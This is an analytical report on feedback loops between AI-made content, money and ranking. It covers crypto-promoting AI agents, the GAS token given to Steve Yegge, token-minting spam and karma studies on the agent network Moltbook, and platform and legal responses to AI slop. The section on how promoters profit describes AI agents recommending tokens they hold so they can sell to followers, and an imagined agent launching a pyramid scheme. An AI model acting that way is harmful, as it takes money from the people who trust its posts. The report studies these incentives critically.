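A study of people who promote crypto, described by the Kelley School of Business, found that a token's price rose by an average of 1.83% in the day after a prominent influencer tweeted about it. The gain was 1.57% after two days, and returns declined substantially from as early as the fifth day. If AIXBT's posts have a similar effect, followers who buy quickly could profit and slower ones could lose money.

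There seems to be no comparable study of AIXBT. Its operator could run one by randomly withholding some of the agent's recommendations and checking whether the tokens in published recommendations did better than those in withheld ones. The operator could also test whether the price of AIXBT's own token affects what the agent posts, by randomly hiding that price from its prompt and comparing the posts written with and without it.

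### How promoters can profit from followers

An agent or its operator can profit by recommending tokens they already hold. Take the pool from the earlier example, with 100 coins and 1,000,000 tokens, and suppose an agent holds another 100,000 tokens. If it sold them straight away, it would receive 9.09 coins. Instead, it recommends the token, and its followers spend 10 coins on it, which raises the price by 21%. The agent then sells its tokens for 10.90 coins. If the followers sell next, they get back only 8.19 of their 10 coins. Their loss of 1.81 coins equals what the agent gained by recommending the token before selling.

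An agent can promote its own holdings without intending to cheat anyone. If its operator tells it to increase their value and lets it post freely, recommending them is an obvious way to succeed. Yu and colleagues found that the main holdings of every agent treasury they examined included at least one token with a total market value below $10 million. Prices of such tokens are usually easy to move. A person who owns a lot of an agent's token has a similar reason to persuade the agent to mention it, as GOAT's early buyers did.

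Some agents can issue a token as well as promote it. Marino and Juels cite an ElizaOS agent called "Token Launcher", which is described as launching memecoins, managing the money in their trading pools and creating viral campaigns. They also imagine an agent that decides to start a pyramid scheme after being told to make money. Nobody has documented such a case, but stopping one could be hard because neither the agent's owner nor the authorities can usually delete a program from a blockchain.

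Groups of buyers can also make a new token look more popular than it is. Pump.fun moves a token's name to the front page each time someone trades it, according to *Resisting Manipulative Bots in Meme Coin Copy Trading*, so people can publicize a token just by trading it. *Coordinated Sniper Cohorts on Pump.fun* (2026) identified 1,012 small groups of wallets that repeatedly appeared together among the first ten buyers of new tokens. The typical group had two wallets and appeared in five launches, but 22 groups appeared in at least 20 launches each.

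This pattern does not prove manipulation, because two wallets may belong to one fast trader or to two traders using the same software. Still, later buyers may mistake several early purchases by one person for interest from several people. The study covers tokens on Pump.fun in general, not just those linked to AI.

Fake engagement on social media can create the same impression. Two Yale researchers examined more than a million tweets about 48 cryptocurrencies created between 2019 and 2021. Cryptocurrencies with more posts from bots tended to have lower long-term returns, according to Blockworks' *Crypto returns are worse if Twitter bots drive engagement*. Bots may have drawn buyers into overpriced tokens, or weak projects may have used more bots.

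Requiring agents to publish their wallets would help followers see whether an agent holds the tokens it recommends. It would also let other traders anticipate the agent's purchases, buy first and sell to it at a higher price. Yu and colleagues cite a theoretical result that investment programs of this kind cannot treat everyone fairly without losing some profit to such traders.

### Tokens for developers who did not ask for them

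People also create tokens about AI developers, hoping the developers will promote them. In January 2026, the software engineer Steve Yegge released Gas Town, a program that manages many AI coding agents at once. On 13 January, someone used the site Bags to launch a token called GAS. Bags lets a token's creator direct its trading fees to another person, and the creator of GAS assigned 99% of the fees to Yegge.

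Yegge learned from a LinkedIn message that the money was waiting. He wrote about the token on 15 January, saying that he was "not endorsing buying crypto" but was very happy that people were doing it. *Funding Open Source?* (2026), on DSHR's Blog, quotes the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine, who reported that the price rose from less than one cent to more than four cents when Yegge posted. Yegge's fees, previously in the tens of thousands of dollars, passed $290,000. Levine put the token's peak market capitalisation at about $40 million, while yyctrader's *GAS Tanks 90% After AI Dev ‘Steps Back’* put it above $60 million.

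Levine wrote that Yegge apparently had nothing to do with creating GAS. Levine suspected that its creator gave Yegge the fees so that he would publicise it, and kept a large number of tokens to sell once the price rose. DSHR's Blog calls the episode a scam and estimates that buyers lost about $3 million, of which about 90% went to the promoters and 10% to Yegge, but does not explain how it reached these figures.

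The token also put pressure on Yegge. On 18 January he thanked its buyers, expressed his "sincere regrets" and said Gas Town needed his full attention. GAS was soon worth only $1.1 million. His withdrawal probably contributed to the fall, but the critic David Gerard says the promoters had begun selling two days earlier.

The money clearly gave Yegge a reason to write about GAS, and the post brought him more money. This feedback loop ran through Yegge's blog, and there is no sign that it changed how Gas Town works or what its coding agents produce. It could have an effect later, since Yegge said the money would help the project.

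Developers can also affect a token's price by rejecting it. yyctrader reports that a token named after RedwoodJS, another software project, fell to almost nothing after the project's developers said they "do not endorse crypto". People who launch such tokens may therefore leave developers to choose between promoting a token they didn't want and disappointing its buyers.

While explaining GAS, Levine joked about an imaginary "Bleebzorx Network", and someone promptly launched a Bleebzorx token and assigned the trading fees to him. The fees had reached about $9,500 by noon the next day. Levine told readers not to buy the token, said he would not collect the money, and promised never to write about the token again, so that nobody would buy it in the hope of more publicity.

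## Karma and token minting on Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents. Outside developers added tokens to it that an agent could earn just by posting. In the site's first two months, most posts were commands to create tokens. Moltbook also has votes, comments and reputation scores, so researchers have used it to study whether agents respond to approval and to one another.

### Accounts, votes and owners

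Moltbook opened on 27 January 2026 and closely resembles Reddit. Agents post and comment in topic forums called submolts and can vote posts and comments up or down. Karma is an agent's running total of approval. The feeds rank posts by score, so votes also affect which posts other agents see.

Each agent is supposed to have a human owner, and people are officially only allowed to watch. Many agents run on OpenClaw, open-source software that lets a language model use its owner's computer and accounts. Moltbook's creator, Matt Schlicht, said agents check the site about every half hour. The site reported more than 1.5 million agents within a week, but the security company Wiz found exposed data that listed only about 17,000 owners, an average of 88 agents each.

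Meta announced in March that it was buying Moltbook. *Meta to acquire Moltbook, social media site for AI agents* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that Schlicht and his co-founder, Ben Parr, were to join Meta's Superintelligence Labs. The site was still running in late 2026. In June it listed about 2.9 million registered agents, about 207,000 of them "human-verified". Far fewer agents post than register. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026), updated in October, counted about 185,000 active agents, with more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments.

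### Paying for posts that nobody reads

Ayan (2026), in *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*, collected 2.19 million posts and 11.25 million comments from Moltbook's first 61 days. Token commands and wallet registrations made up 62.8% of the posts. Most of them followed MBC-20, a set of rules that outside developers had adapted from a similar scheme on Bitcoin. A typical post consisted of a single line:

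`{"p":"mbc-20","op":"mint","tick":"CLAW","amt":"100"}`

The line names the protocol, the operation (minting, which means claiming new tokens), the token and the amount. Moltbook treats this as ordinary text. An index on another website scans Moltbook's posts for such commands and credits the agent with 100 CLAW. An agent with a linked wallet can then claim the tokens on a public blockchain. Other commands create a new token with a maximum supply, link a wallet or transfer tokens. Ayan found at least 29 different tokens.

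The reward does not depend on whether anyone reads or likes the post. If CLAW sold for a hundredth of a cent, each of these posts would earn one cent, and 10,000 of them would earn $100. Unlike someone who makes AI videos for payouts, someone who mints tokens doesn't need an occasional hit, only more posts, which they can get by running more agents. A short script can write the command, so the agent's language model may not be involved.

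The commands have no other obvious use, which is unusually good evidence that the reward produced the posts. Only 8.2% of these posts received any comment, compared with 61.3% of conversational posts. But Ayan did not track token prices or owners' decisions, so the study does not show whether earnings from minting led to more minting. Researchers could test this by checking whether agents minted a token more often when its price rose and stopped once it reached its maximum supply.

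Posting peaked on 9 February, when 96% of 371,221 posts were token-related. That day, 73,750 agents posted for the first time, about 43% of all the agents that posted during the two months. This suggests that people had set up or switched on many agents just to mint tokens.

Most agents that minted tokens posted nothing but token commands. Ayan counted 109,959 agents that posted only token commands, 56,417 that posted only conversation and 6,362 (3.7% of the total) that posted both. Of the agents that posted both and were active for at least a week, 59% devoted a larger share of their posts to conversation in the second half of their activity, and 19% devoted a smaller share. The agents that moved toward conversation may have received new instructions from their owners, or minting may have become less profitable.

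This shift is weak evidence that agents came to prefer conversation, because minting fell across the whole site after mid-February. By March, agents were posting about as much conversation as token commands each day. Conversation had grown steadily, but most of the change came from the fall in minting.

### Deleted posts and fading conversations

Moltbook deleted many of the minting posts, so researchers who collected data at different times got very different data. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2026) compares posts downloaded on 9 February with a second download a week later. Between the two, the site removed 57,093 posts, 87% of which contained words typical of token spam. It removed 89% of the first download's posts from 9 February.

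Even with spam excluded, the average number of comments per post fell from 31.7 before 7 February to 8.3 over the next three days and 1.7 over the week after that. The first drop occurred because there were fewer enormous threads. The typical post was little affected, since the ratio of mean to median that Chen and colleagues report implies that the median stayed at about four comments. By the third period the median had fallen to zero, so the typical post was getting no reply.

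Even very long threads contained little conversation. Ayan found that 3,504 posts received more than half of all comments, and that most of these comments were short, formulaic replies from a few bots.

### Whether agents respond to karma

Agents on Moltbook get few votes to respond to. According to *Form Without Function* (2026), 53.9% of posts and 97.3% of comments had no upvotes. Downvotes on posts equalled 0.6% of upvotes, whereas on Reddit they typically account for 10 to 20% of votes. De Marzo and colleagues found that upvotes rise less than proportionally with the size of a discussion, unlike on human sites.

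This scarcity weakens the shuffled-score test by Li, Li and Zhou, which found no sign that agents adapt to votes. The test compared the top three posts with the bottom three in each batch of ten. If most posts in a batch had no votes, the choice of top and bottom posts was close to random even before the shuffling, so the test could easily have missed a real response. Repeating it only on batches in which some posts scored far higher than others would be more informative.

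Feng and colleagues reported that agents posted more after their most upvoted post, especially agents with high karma. But the collapse in engagement could produce this pattern even if agents didn't respond to votes. If posts attracted more votes in the site's first days, an agent's most upvoted post would usually be early, and most of its other posts would come later. A fairer comparison would match each agent with another that joined on the same day and posted equally often but had no popular post.

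*The Moltbook Files* (2026) says in its literature review that earlier work found a shift toward upvoted patterns on Moltbook. The result from Feng and colleagues does not establish such a shift, because they measured whether posts moved away from the agent's own profile, and a post can do that without becoming more like popular posts.

Agents do write about karma. In a post that Ayan quotes, an agent complains that most agents write "high-frequency, low-value comments to farm Karma", and in one that Chen and colleagues quote, an agent argues that the site rewards "reaction over truth, utility, or reliability". Such complaints are weak evidence of what agents do, since Reddit users have made them for years and language models are trained on a lot of Reddit text.

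### Early accounts and popular themes

Votes could still determine which agents get attention, even if they do not change what any agent writes. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) studied 20,040 posts from the site's first 12 days. The top 1% of accounts received 97% of the upvotes. The earliest quarter of accounts to post received an average of 1,692 upvotes each (median 21), compared with 1.9 (median 1) for the latest quarter.

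An early lead may have grown because the feeds favour posts with high scores. But early accounts also had more time to collect votes and faced less competition, and some may have had more skilled owners or been promoted by the site. Price and colleagues therefore do not claim that early popularity caused later popularity.

The vote totals are suspicious. One post in this dataset had 886,840 upvotes, although only 15,083 accounts had posted or commented. Huge numbers of silent accounts may have voted, or someone may have inflated the count. The highest total in *Form Without Function*, which covers many more posts, was 7,858. With 88 agents per owner, even an accurate count could greatly overstate how many owners had agents that liked a post.

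Ting, Minetaki and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis*, found that agents with more karma tended to have more followers (r = 0.43), while the number of posts was more weakly correlated with followers (r = 0.25). They take this as a sign that agents follow others with a good record. Another possible explanation is that a highly ranked post brings its author karma and followers, without any agent checking the author's record. The sample was small (3,050 posts).

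Popular themes could spread if owners or new agents copied them, even if existing agents never changed. The available studies do not test this directly. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) placed 31% of English-language posts from roughly the first week under consciousness and identity. Ayan placed 7% of conversational posts from a two-month period in a similar category. The difference may not reflect a decline, because the two studies sorted posts differently and Ayan left 36% in a miscellaneous group.

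To test whether votes spread themes, researchers would need to classify posts by theme in the same way each week and check whether themes that received many votes one week made up a larger share of posts the next. They would also need to account for outside news, agents that share a language model, and the kind of drift seen in the transmission chains.

### Replies that leave no trace

Agents seem to read the posts they comment on. Ayan measured how similar each comment was in meaning to the post above it, on a scale where 1 means identical. The average was 0.182 for real pairs and 0.117 for random ones, a difference that is small but too consistent to be chance. However, 93% of comments replied to a post rather than to another comment, so extended exchanges were rare.

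Agents also posted about the minting in forums that had nothing to do with tokens. Feng and colleagues found 886 such posts, and about a third were complaints. One agent wrote that "every other post is mbc-20 mint spam". The researchers also found that hostile comments were more likely later in a thread if there had been some early on. The early comments may have prompted the later ones, though a provocative topic could have caused both.

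These reactions do not seem to last. Li, Li and Zhou compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on another agent's post with the 20 it wrote afterwards. The later posts were no closer in meaning to the post it had commented on. They ran the same comparison with random posts from the same day, to allow for subjects everyone was discussing, and got nearly the same result.

A language model can respond to text in its prompt and be unaffected once that text is gone, which would explain both findings. An agent might change more if it saved what it read. A few posts could also have influenced many agents without noticeably changing the average.

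Li, Li and Zhou also looked for lasting leaders, but the agents at the centre of the comment network changed from day to day. When the researchers posted questions about which users or posts were influential, the answers did not converge, and agents often cited users or posts that did not exist. These findings are compatible with the large vote totals of early accounts, because an account keeps its karma after other agents stop replying to it.

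### What mixing in minting posts does to the results

The studies handled minting differently. The table gives reciprocity (the share of commenting relationships that went both ways) where a study reports it.

| Study | Period | Treatment of minting posts | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price and colleagues | 28 January to 8 February | Mixed with conversation | 1.0% |
| Li, Ma and colleagues | Launch to 4 February | In a theme with other market posts (18%) | Low |
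| Chen and colleagues | 27 January to 16 February | Mostly removed | |
| Feng and colleagues | 27 January to 28 February | Mixed in, 57.2% of posts | 2.9% |
| Ayan | 27 January to 29 March | Separated | 2.7% |

Minting posts make some results hard to interpret. Feng and colleagues found that only 5.8% of posts clearly matched the interests in the agent's profile, compared with 11.0% of comments. A minting command would match almost no agent's stated interests, so minting could account for some of this difference. Minting could also make agents look less responsive to votes, because an agent that posts the same command hundreds of times has no content to adapt.

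The figures do not support Ayan's suggestion that minting also explains why earlier studies found so little mutual exchange. Reciprocity among conversational posts was 2.7%, almost the same as the 2.9% that Feng and colleagues found with minting included. Minting posts rarely get comments, so they add few relationships to the calculation. Price and colleagues may have found a lower figure partly because their data included at most 100 comments per post and no replies to comments.

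### Agents or people?

None of these comparisons can show which agents acted on their own. Ayan could not tell whether an agent was autonomous, directed by a person or operated by one, because Moltbook did not verify this. If an agent's posts changed after one became popular, the model might have reacted to the votes, or its owner might have seen them and written new instructions. Both would be feedback loops, but the second would pass through a person.

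People wrote or staged some of the best-known posts. The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* reports that human users exploited the site's poor security to stage one in which an agent appeared to urge others to invent a secret language. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), which tries to separate human influence from agents' own behaviour, notes that anyone with an API key (a code that gives a program access to the site) could post as any registered agent. It also cites Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who found that several viral screenshots either traced back to people's marketing accounts or showed posts that never existed.

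In February, Moltbook added a puzzle that language models can solve much faster than people. A person can still get past it by giving it to a model, and solving it doesn't show who decided what to post. A certificate like TEE_HEE's would at least rule out interference after an agent starts.

Price and colleagues found that 54.8% of posts came in the six busiest hours of the day, although agents that check the site every half hour should post around the clock. People may have been prompting the agents, or the agents may have run on computers that their owners switched off at night. About two-fifths of the posts came from a single day, 2 February, so one burst of activity could explain much of the pattern. Even regular posting would not prove autonomy, because a person can schedule posts.

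Researchers could avoid the problem by running their own agents on the site. They would know each agent's instructions and could keep people from changing them. If they showed half the agents their real vote counts and the other half shuffled ones, any systematic difference in what the two groups posted next would come from the votes.

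## What changes in pay, ranking and law have achieved

A platform can weaken the feedback loop by refusing to pay for certain content, showing it to fewer people, labelling it as AI-made, or removing it. The table groups some recent measures by the part of the loop they act on. Most come from a list Hutchinson published in August 2026.

| Platform | Measure | Link it acts on |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | No income for repetitive or manipulative videos, or for AI "experts" | Pay |
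| YouTube | No subscription payouts for fully AI-generated music | Pay |
| X | Limits on earnings from AI deepfakes | Pay |
| Meta | Less exposure for some accounts that post a lot of AI content | Ranking |
| Snapchat | No recommendations for wholly AI-generated videos in its Spotlight feed | Ranking |
| Deezer | No recommendations for AI tracks it detects | Ranking |
| Pinterest | A setting that limits AI content in a user's feed | User's choice |
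| TikTok | More AI labels and lessons for users | Audience's reaction |
| Tidal | A ban on AI-generated music | Publication |

Companies often say how much they removed. They seldom publish evidence that operators then made less of it, or that audiences were better off.

### YouTube's payment rules

YouTube reworded its payment rules in July 2026. YouTube now lists three kinds of content that cannot earn money through its Partner Program:

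- Generic or repetitive content, such as videos that put characters "in the same situation over and over again with the same outcome".
- Unsatisfying or off-putting content, such as a series about animals in exaggerated distress, or realistic images of a celebrity death that never happened.
- AI personas that pose as human experts on health, law, finance or politics.

The first description fits the Indian monkey channel that led Kapwing's ranking. TechRepublic's *YouTube Tightens Monetization Rules for AI-Generated and Low-Quality Content* (2026) says the changes took effect on 16 July. But a company spokesperson said, "This is not a new policy," according to Tubefilter's *YouTube clarifies that creators can’t monetize “generic or repetitive content”* (2026).

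In June, YouTube already refused to pay for mass-produced AI videos made from templates, but it accepted a channel if the average viewer could clearly tell its videos apart. YouTube has since dropped that test from its published policy and now asks for creative, educational or other value. It has also added general rules against emotional manipulation and AI experts. YouTube may have applied these standards privately before it published them.

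After a violation, YouTube can stop paying a whole channel and withhold money it has already earned. People upload more than 20 million videos a day, so reviewers may concentrate on a channel's most viewed and newest videos. This makes sense because a few hits pay for all the failures. In the earlier example, ten hits earned twice what all 1,000 videos cost. If each hit were on a different channel, YouTube would have to stop paying six of those channels before the operator lost money.

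There seem to be no public figures on how many channels lost their income under the new wording, or on what those channels uploaded afterwards. YouTube could estimate how losing income affected uploads by comparing channels that narrowly failed a review with channels that narrowly passed.

Some human creators say the clean-up has hurt them. *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* (Constantin, 2026) reports complaints from people who make their own videos but never appear in them, and who believe the ranking now favours hosts on camera. A visible face is a poor test of human work, since AI can generate faces and plenty of people narrate off screen. The complaints do not show how many creators lost views, or whether the clean-up was the cause. YouTube has also made at least one clear mistake over pay. An article linked in *YouTube Reportedly Planning To Demonetize AI-Generated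 Music* (Kotzer, 2026) says that YouTube apologised and restored income to a patient who has ALS, a disease that can take away speech, and who speaks with an AI voice.

### Music and the shared pool

On 4 December 2026, YouTube said it was excluding fully AI-generated tracks from subscription payouts. It said subscribers' money "should benefit the people who make the music" (quoted in Hutchinson, 2026, *YouTube demonetizes AI-generated music*). The tracks can still earn money through YouTube's ordinary advertising programme, according to a *Variety* report cited by Kotzer. Songs that use AI only as a production aid keep their subscription payouts (Boles, 2026, *YouTube cuts fully AI music from subscription payouts*).

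The rule will probably raise human musicians' income only slightly. If AI tracks account for 2% of plays, which is in the range Deezer reports, excluding them raises the payment for every other play by about 2%. The rule could still deter uploads, because someone who uploads only AI tracks loses all their subscription income. It also gives uploaders a reason to add a few human vocals and argue that the track is no longer fully AI.

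Creative Bloq's *If Apple and Spotify are cracking down on AI slop* argues that subscription services, which pay artists from a shared pool, have a stronger motive to act than YouTube, which mostly sells advertising. The December decision fits this argument, since it applied to the part of YouTube's business that has such a pool. But YouTube also needs good relations with record companies, which could explain the decision equally well.

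Since 2024, Spotify has paid recording royalties only on tracks with at least 1,000 streams in the previous year, regardless of how they were made. This removes the income from tracks that almost nobody plays, but it would not have stopped Michael Smith. His planned 661,440 plays a day, spread across 10,000 songs, would have given each song about 24,000 plays a year.

Tidal went furthest. It had already stopped paying royalties on AI music, and in November 2026 it banned such music altogether. According to the headline of an article that Kotzer links to, Tidal deleted 29 million songs. The effect on listening was probably small if Tidal's users resembled Deezer's, who rarely played such songs.

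### When a channel loses its payouts

A channel that loses its payouts may have other income. Suppose an AI channel gets 10 million views a month and YouTube pays $0.10 per thousand, or $1,000. The owner also sells a $20 guide to making money with AI videos and makes one sale per 200,000 views. Those 50 sales bring in another $1,000. The videos cost $500, so the monthly profit is $1,500.

If YouTube stops the payouts but leaves the videos up, the profit falls to $500. The owner still has a reason to continue, but now depends entirely on sales. If exaggerated claims about earnings doubled the number of buyers, the profit would return to $1,500. The payment rule would then have shifted the owner's incentive from attracting views to attracting gullible buyers.

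The owner could launch a token instead. At Pump.fun's creator fee of 0.3%, people would have to trade about $333,000 of it each month to replace the lost $1,000. Most tokens don't reach that volume, but the owner needs only one that does. Another YouTube rule might apply, since Google's *Spam Policy* bans promoting "get rich quick" investment schemes and allows YouTube to terminate the channel. An owner who mentions the token only on X or Telegram would be harder to catch.

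Withholding pay should work best on channels whose only income is payouts, and worst on those that use videos to attract customers. Fake film trailers show its limits. *Deadline* reported in 2025 that YouTube had stopped paying several channels that made them. But two of the biggest, Screen Culture and KH Studio, stayed up until December, when YouTube terminated them for repeated violations, according to OECD's *YouTube Shuts Down AI-Generated Fake Movie Trailer Channels* (2025). By then they had more than a billion views.

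### What removal counts leave out

In January 2026, Kapwing reported that YouTube had removed 16 of the 100 most-subscribed AI slop channels. According to Net Influencer, 11 had disappeared and five remained without videos. Together, the 16 channels had 4.7 billion views and 35 million subscribers, and earned an estimated $9.8 million a year. Tubefilter's *YouTube has banned some slop channels* (2026) gives a count of at least 18 deleted or hidden channels.

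These channels were large but had only about 7.5% of the views Kapwing counted across its 278 slop channels. The Indian monkey channel still had more than 400 videos online, according to Digital Camera World's *YouTube gets tough on "AI slop"*. Two months later, DFRLab described the network of AI war-news channels, which had nearly two billion views.

The 4.7 billion views also came before the removals. Removing a channel helps by preventing future views, and how many it prevents depends on what people watch instead. If a removed channel would have had 100 million more views, and similar channels pick up 80 million of them, the removal prevents 20 million. YouTube has the data to estimate this number, but it can't be worked out from a channel's lifetime views alone.

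*Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse* (Liu, Orten and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google researchers, describes a system that judges groups of accounts instead of single videos. One part looks for scripts that follow a template and for channels that post faster than a person could. Another finds accounts that probably share the same software or source. If enough accounts in a group use the same pattern, the system terminates the whole group.

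Over six months, the system terminated 50,000 groups containing 130,000 channels, according to Fstoppers' *How a Google Machine Terminated 130,000 AI Slop YouTube Channels*. The paper identifies the platform only as a "major Online Video Platform", so it may or may not be YouTube. This approach could work well against someone who runs many accounts and copies the most successful ones, because one detection can end all of them, but it is less suited to unconnected people who learned the same method from a tutorial.

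Fewer than 1% of the terminations were overturned, but this figure counts only people who appealed and won. If one in ten wrongly terminated owners appealed and won, a 1% overturn rate would mean that 10% of the terminations were mistakes. Fstoppers also cites a warning by the newsletter writer Jim Louderback that an ordinary media company with shared templates and a fixed schedule can look like a slop network.

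Better evidence on removing AI content comes from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where contributors earn reputation but no money. Eighteen of its communities banned AI-written answers within about four months of ChatGPT's release. *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026) compares these communities with similar ones that had no ban, before and after the bans began.

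After the ban, the number of questions rose by 13% relative to the comparison group, but the share that received an accepted answer within the usual time fell by 3.3%. People also wrote longer and more sociable posts. These changes occurred only in communities outside science and technology. Where AI gave reliable answers and people cared less about social contact, the ban mainly caused delays.

Communities chose whether to ban AI answers, so those that did may have differed from the others in ways the researchers could not measure. Still, unlike the platforms' removal counts, this study includes a comparison group and an outcome that matters to users.

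### Ranking

Meta has tested a change in ranking on its own users. In *Detecting AI-Generated Content on Social Media with Multi-modal Language Models*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to recognise AI images and videos and ran it on every post with more than 500 views. They identified accounts that posted an excessive amount of AI content and showed those accounts' posts less to new and occasional users. After six weeks, occasional users viewed 0.21% more posts than a control group.

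The researchers conclude that the change improved people's experience, but they measured only engagement. They also exempted accounts with high engagement, so Meta demoted only the operators whose AI posts were doing badly. This leaves the strongest part of the feedback loop intact.

The detector was right about 89% of the posts it flagged and found 85% of the AI posts in the test. The researchers had labelled those posts largely by whether the text or comments mentioned AI, so the true accuracy is uncertain. The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common AI posts are. If they made up 15% of the test, as they did of the training data, the detector wrongly flagged about 2% of the other posts. At the same error rate, about three in ten flags would be wrong on a feed where only 5% of posts were AI-generated. Judging an account on many posts reduces random mistakes, but not mistakes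 about a particular style, such as glossy digital art.

Platforms can also use viewers' opinions to rank videos. YouTube has been testing a survey in which viewers rate how much a video feels like AI slop on a five-point scale. These ratings could be a better proxy for quality than views, because people often watch things they don't respect. But viewers are bad at spotting AI, and Constantin reports a concern that Google could use the answers to train its own video models. If it did, the survey would create a new feedback loop in which the models learn to make videos that viewers don't recognise as slop.

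Bridging-based ranking favours posts that win approval from opposing groups. Suppose a partisan slogan pleases 90% of one group and 10% of the other, while a useful explanation pleases 45% of each. If the groups are the same size, the slogan has the higher average approval, 50% to 45%. But if each post is ranked by its approval in whichever group likes it less, the explanation comes first, 45% to 10%.

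X uses a related method to decide which Community Notes, short corrections that users write, appear under posts. Its program estimates each rater's leaning from past ratings and publishes a note only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Applied to a whole feed, the method would take away the reward for attacking the other side. This matters because moving hostile posts down a feed made people slightly warmer towards their opponents. But a true statement may fail the method's test because one group dislikes it.

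Bridging would do little about most AI slop. Groups that usually disagree may both enjoy a picture of a dog carved from a watermelon, so the picture could rise in the ranking. An operator could also run accounts that imitate each group and have them approve the same post.

### Labels and user controls

Labels on AI content are meant to change how audiences react, and experiments have produced conflicting estimates of how much they reduce engagement. They also need to be on the right posts to work. According to RouteNote, YouTube can now add a label automatically if the creator does not. The label is permanent if the video was made with YouTube's own AI tools or carries C2PA metadata, a signed record of how a file was made, showing that it was entirely AI-generated. Creators can appeal some other labels.

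A provenance mark is good evidence that a file came from AI. Its absence is almost no evidence that the file didn't, because many generators add no marks and a screenshot usually loses the metadata. Google's SynthID hides a watermark in the image itself, which is harder to remove, but its detector recognises only files from systems that use SynthID. Indicator audited AI labelling on several platforms and found them falling far short of their promises.

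Settings that hide AI content depend on the same labels. Indicator suggests that if enough people used these settings, slop would lose its audience and operators would lose their incentive. If 20% of users switched on a filter that caught 30% of AI videos, operators would lose only 6% of their views. A filter that caught 85% would raise that to 17%. The operator in the earlier example would still break even after losing half its views, so about 59% of users would have to switch on the better filter to make it unprofitable.

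A filter can be worthwhile for the people who use it even if no operator changes anything. Wrongly filtering a creator also does less harm than wrongly banning one, because the creator loses only part of their audience.

### Judging by origin or by quality

YouTube judges music by whether AI made the whole track, and video by whether the result is repetitive, manipulative or deceptive. Matt Halprin, its head of trust and safety, told creators that AI can help people make more good videos, and that the company wants to pay for them. Its chief executive, Neal Mohan, has also promised to support good AI content while fighting slop, as Bloomberg's *YouTube CEO Says Battling ‘AI Slop’ Top a Priority in 2026* (2026) reports.

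One argument for judging songs by origin is fairness. If listeners pay a subscription to support musicians, it is reasonable to keep the money for musicians, even if some AI songs are excellent. A rule about origin also means the platform does not have to decide which songs are good, a decision in which it has a financial interest. The rule addresses volume directly too, since a person cannot record 10,000 songs a month.

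Whether a video was made with AI doesn't reliably show whether it is harmful. In Kapwing's test of YouTube Shorts, 165 videos counted as "brainrot" but only 104 as AI-generated, according to Net Influencer. At least 61 of the brainrot videos must have been made without AI, so a rule aimed at AI-generated videos would miss them. The same rule could take income from someone who needs an AI voice to speak.

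Judging videos by quality avoids both problems, but someone has to decide what is "generic" across millions of videos. Halprin explained the rule on manipulative videos by saying that viewers find them off-putting and may not return to the channel or even the platform, so judging quality is partly a matter of judging what keeps viewers coming back. A narrower test, whether a video deceives people, would catch invented war news whoever made it, but would allow an unlimited number of harmless monkey videos.

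The criterion should depend on the rule's purpose. It is sensible to consider whether a person or an AI made a work when dividing a pool of money meant for human artists, but decisions about what to remove are better based on whether the work is deceptive. For ranking, knowing whether viewers were glad they watched is more useful than either.

### What the law covers

Laws mostly regulate disclosure, fraud and particular dangers to users. None of the laws below directly limits using audience reactions to shape an AI system's output.

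Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to add machine-readable marks to its output. People and firms that use AI to make deepfakes must disclose it. They must also disclose AI text they publish to inform the public, unless a person reviews it and takes editorial responsibility. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving generators already on the market until February 2027 to add the marks. These duties may help platforms detect AI content, but low-quality AI content can still earn money when it is labelled.

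The **EU Digital Services Act** requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including those from their recommendation systems, and to pay for independent audits each year. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover. The list of systems they must examine includes ranking, moderation and advertising but does not name payments to creators. The Act also lets approved researchers request internal data, which could allow outsiders to compare channels before and after a change in pay. Smaller sites are exempt from these duties, probably including most of those where agents and tokens first appear.

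**US rules on fake reviews and engagement.** Since October 2024, a Federal Trade Commission rule has banned fake reviews, including AI-written ones. It also bans buying or selling fake followers and views for commercial purposes, though buyers are liable only if they knew or should have known that the followers or views were fake. The rule does not apply when real people like a misleading post.

In February 2025, staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission said that typical memecoins are not securities, because buyers are not investing in a business and expect to profit from other people's enthusiasm rather than a promoter's work. Buyers therefore lack the protection of federal securities law, though other laws against fraud still apply. The statement has no legal force of its own. Its reasoning fits the GOAT memecoin fairly well, but fits less well when a developer promises to improve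 an agent, trade on holders' behalf or use the agent's revenue to buy back tokens.

New York's law on companion chatbots took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and, in some circumstances, to remind people that they are talking to a machine. An early version of California's bill would have restricted unpredictable rewards that encourage people to keep chatting, but legislators dropped that provision. Neither law stops a company from releasing whichever version of a companion brings the most users back. Companies' first annual reports to California are due in July 2027, so it is too early to measure the effect.

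All these laws require a person or company to hold responsible. Finding one would be fairly easy for Truth Terminal, because Ayrey approved its posts and controlled its wallet. It is harder for GOAT, because the token's anonymous creator, the traders and Ayrey could each say that somebody else caused the price to rise.

The developers of an agent like TEE_HEE deliberately give up control of its accounts. A court still has reason to hold them responsible, because they chose its instructions and switched it on. But a judgment against them may not stop the agent if they are anonymous or if the program runs on computers they do not own. Regulators may then have more success with the companies the agent depends on, such as the platform that hosts its posts, the service that runs its model and the exchange that turns its tokens into money.
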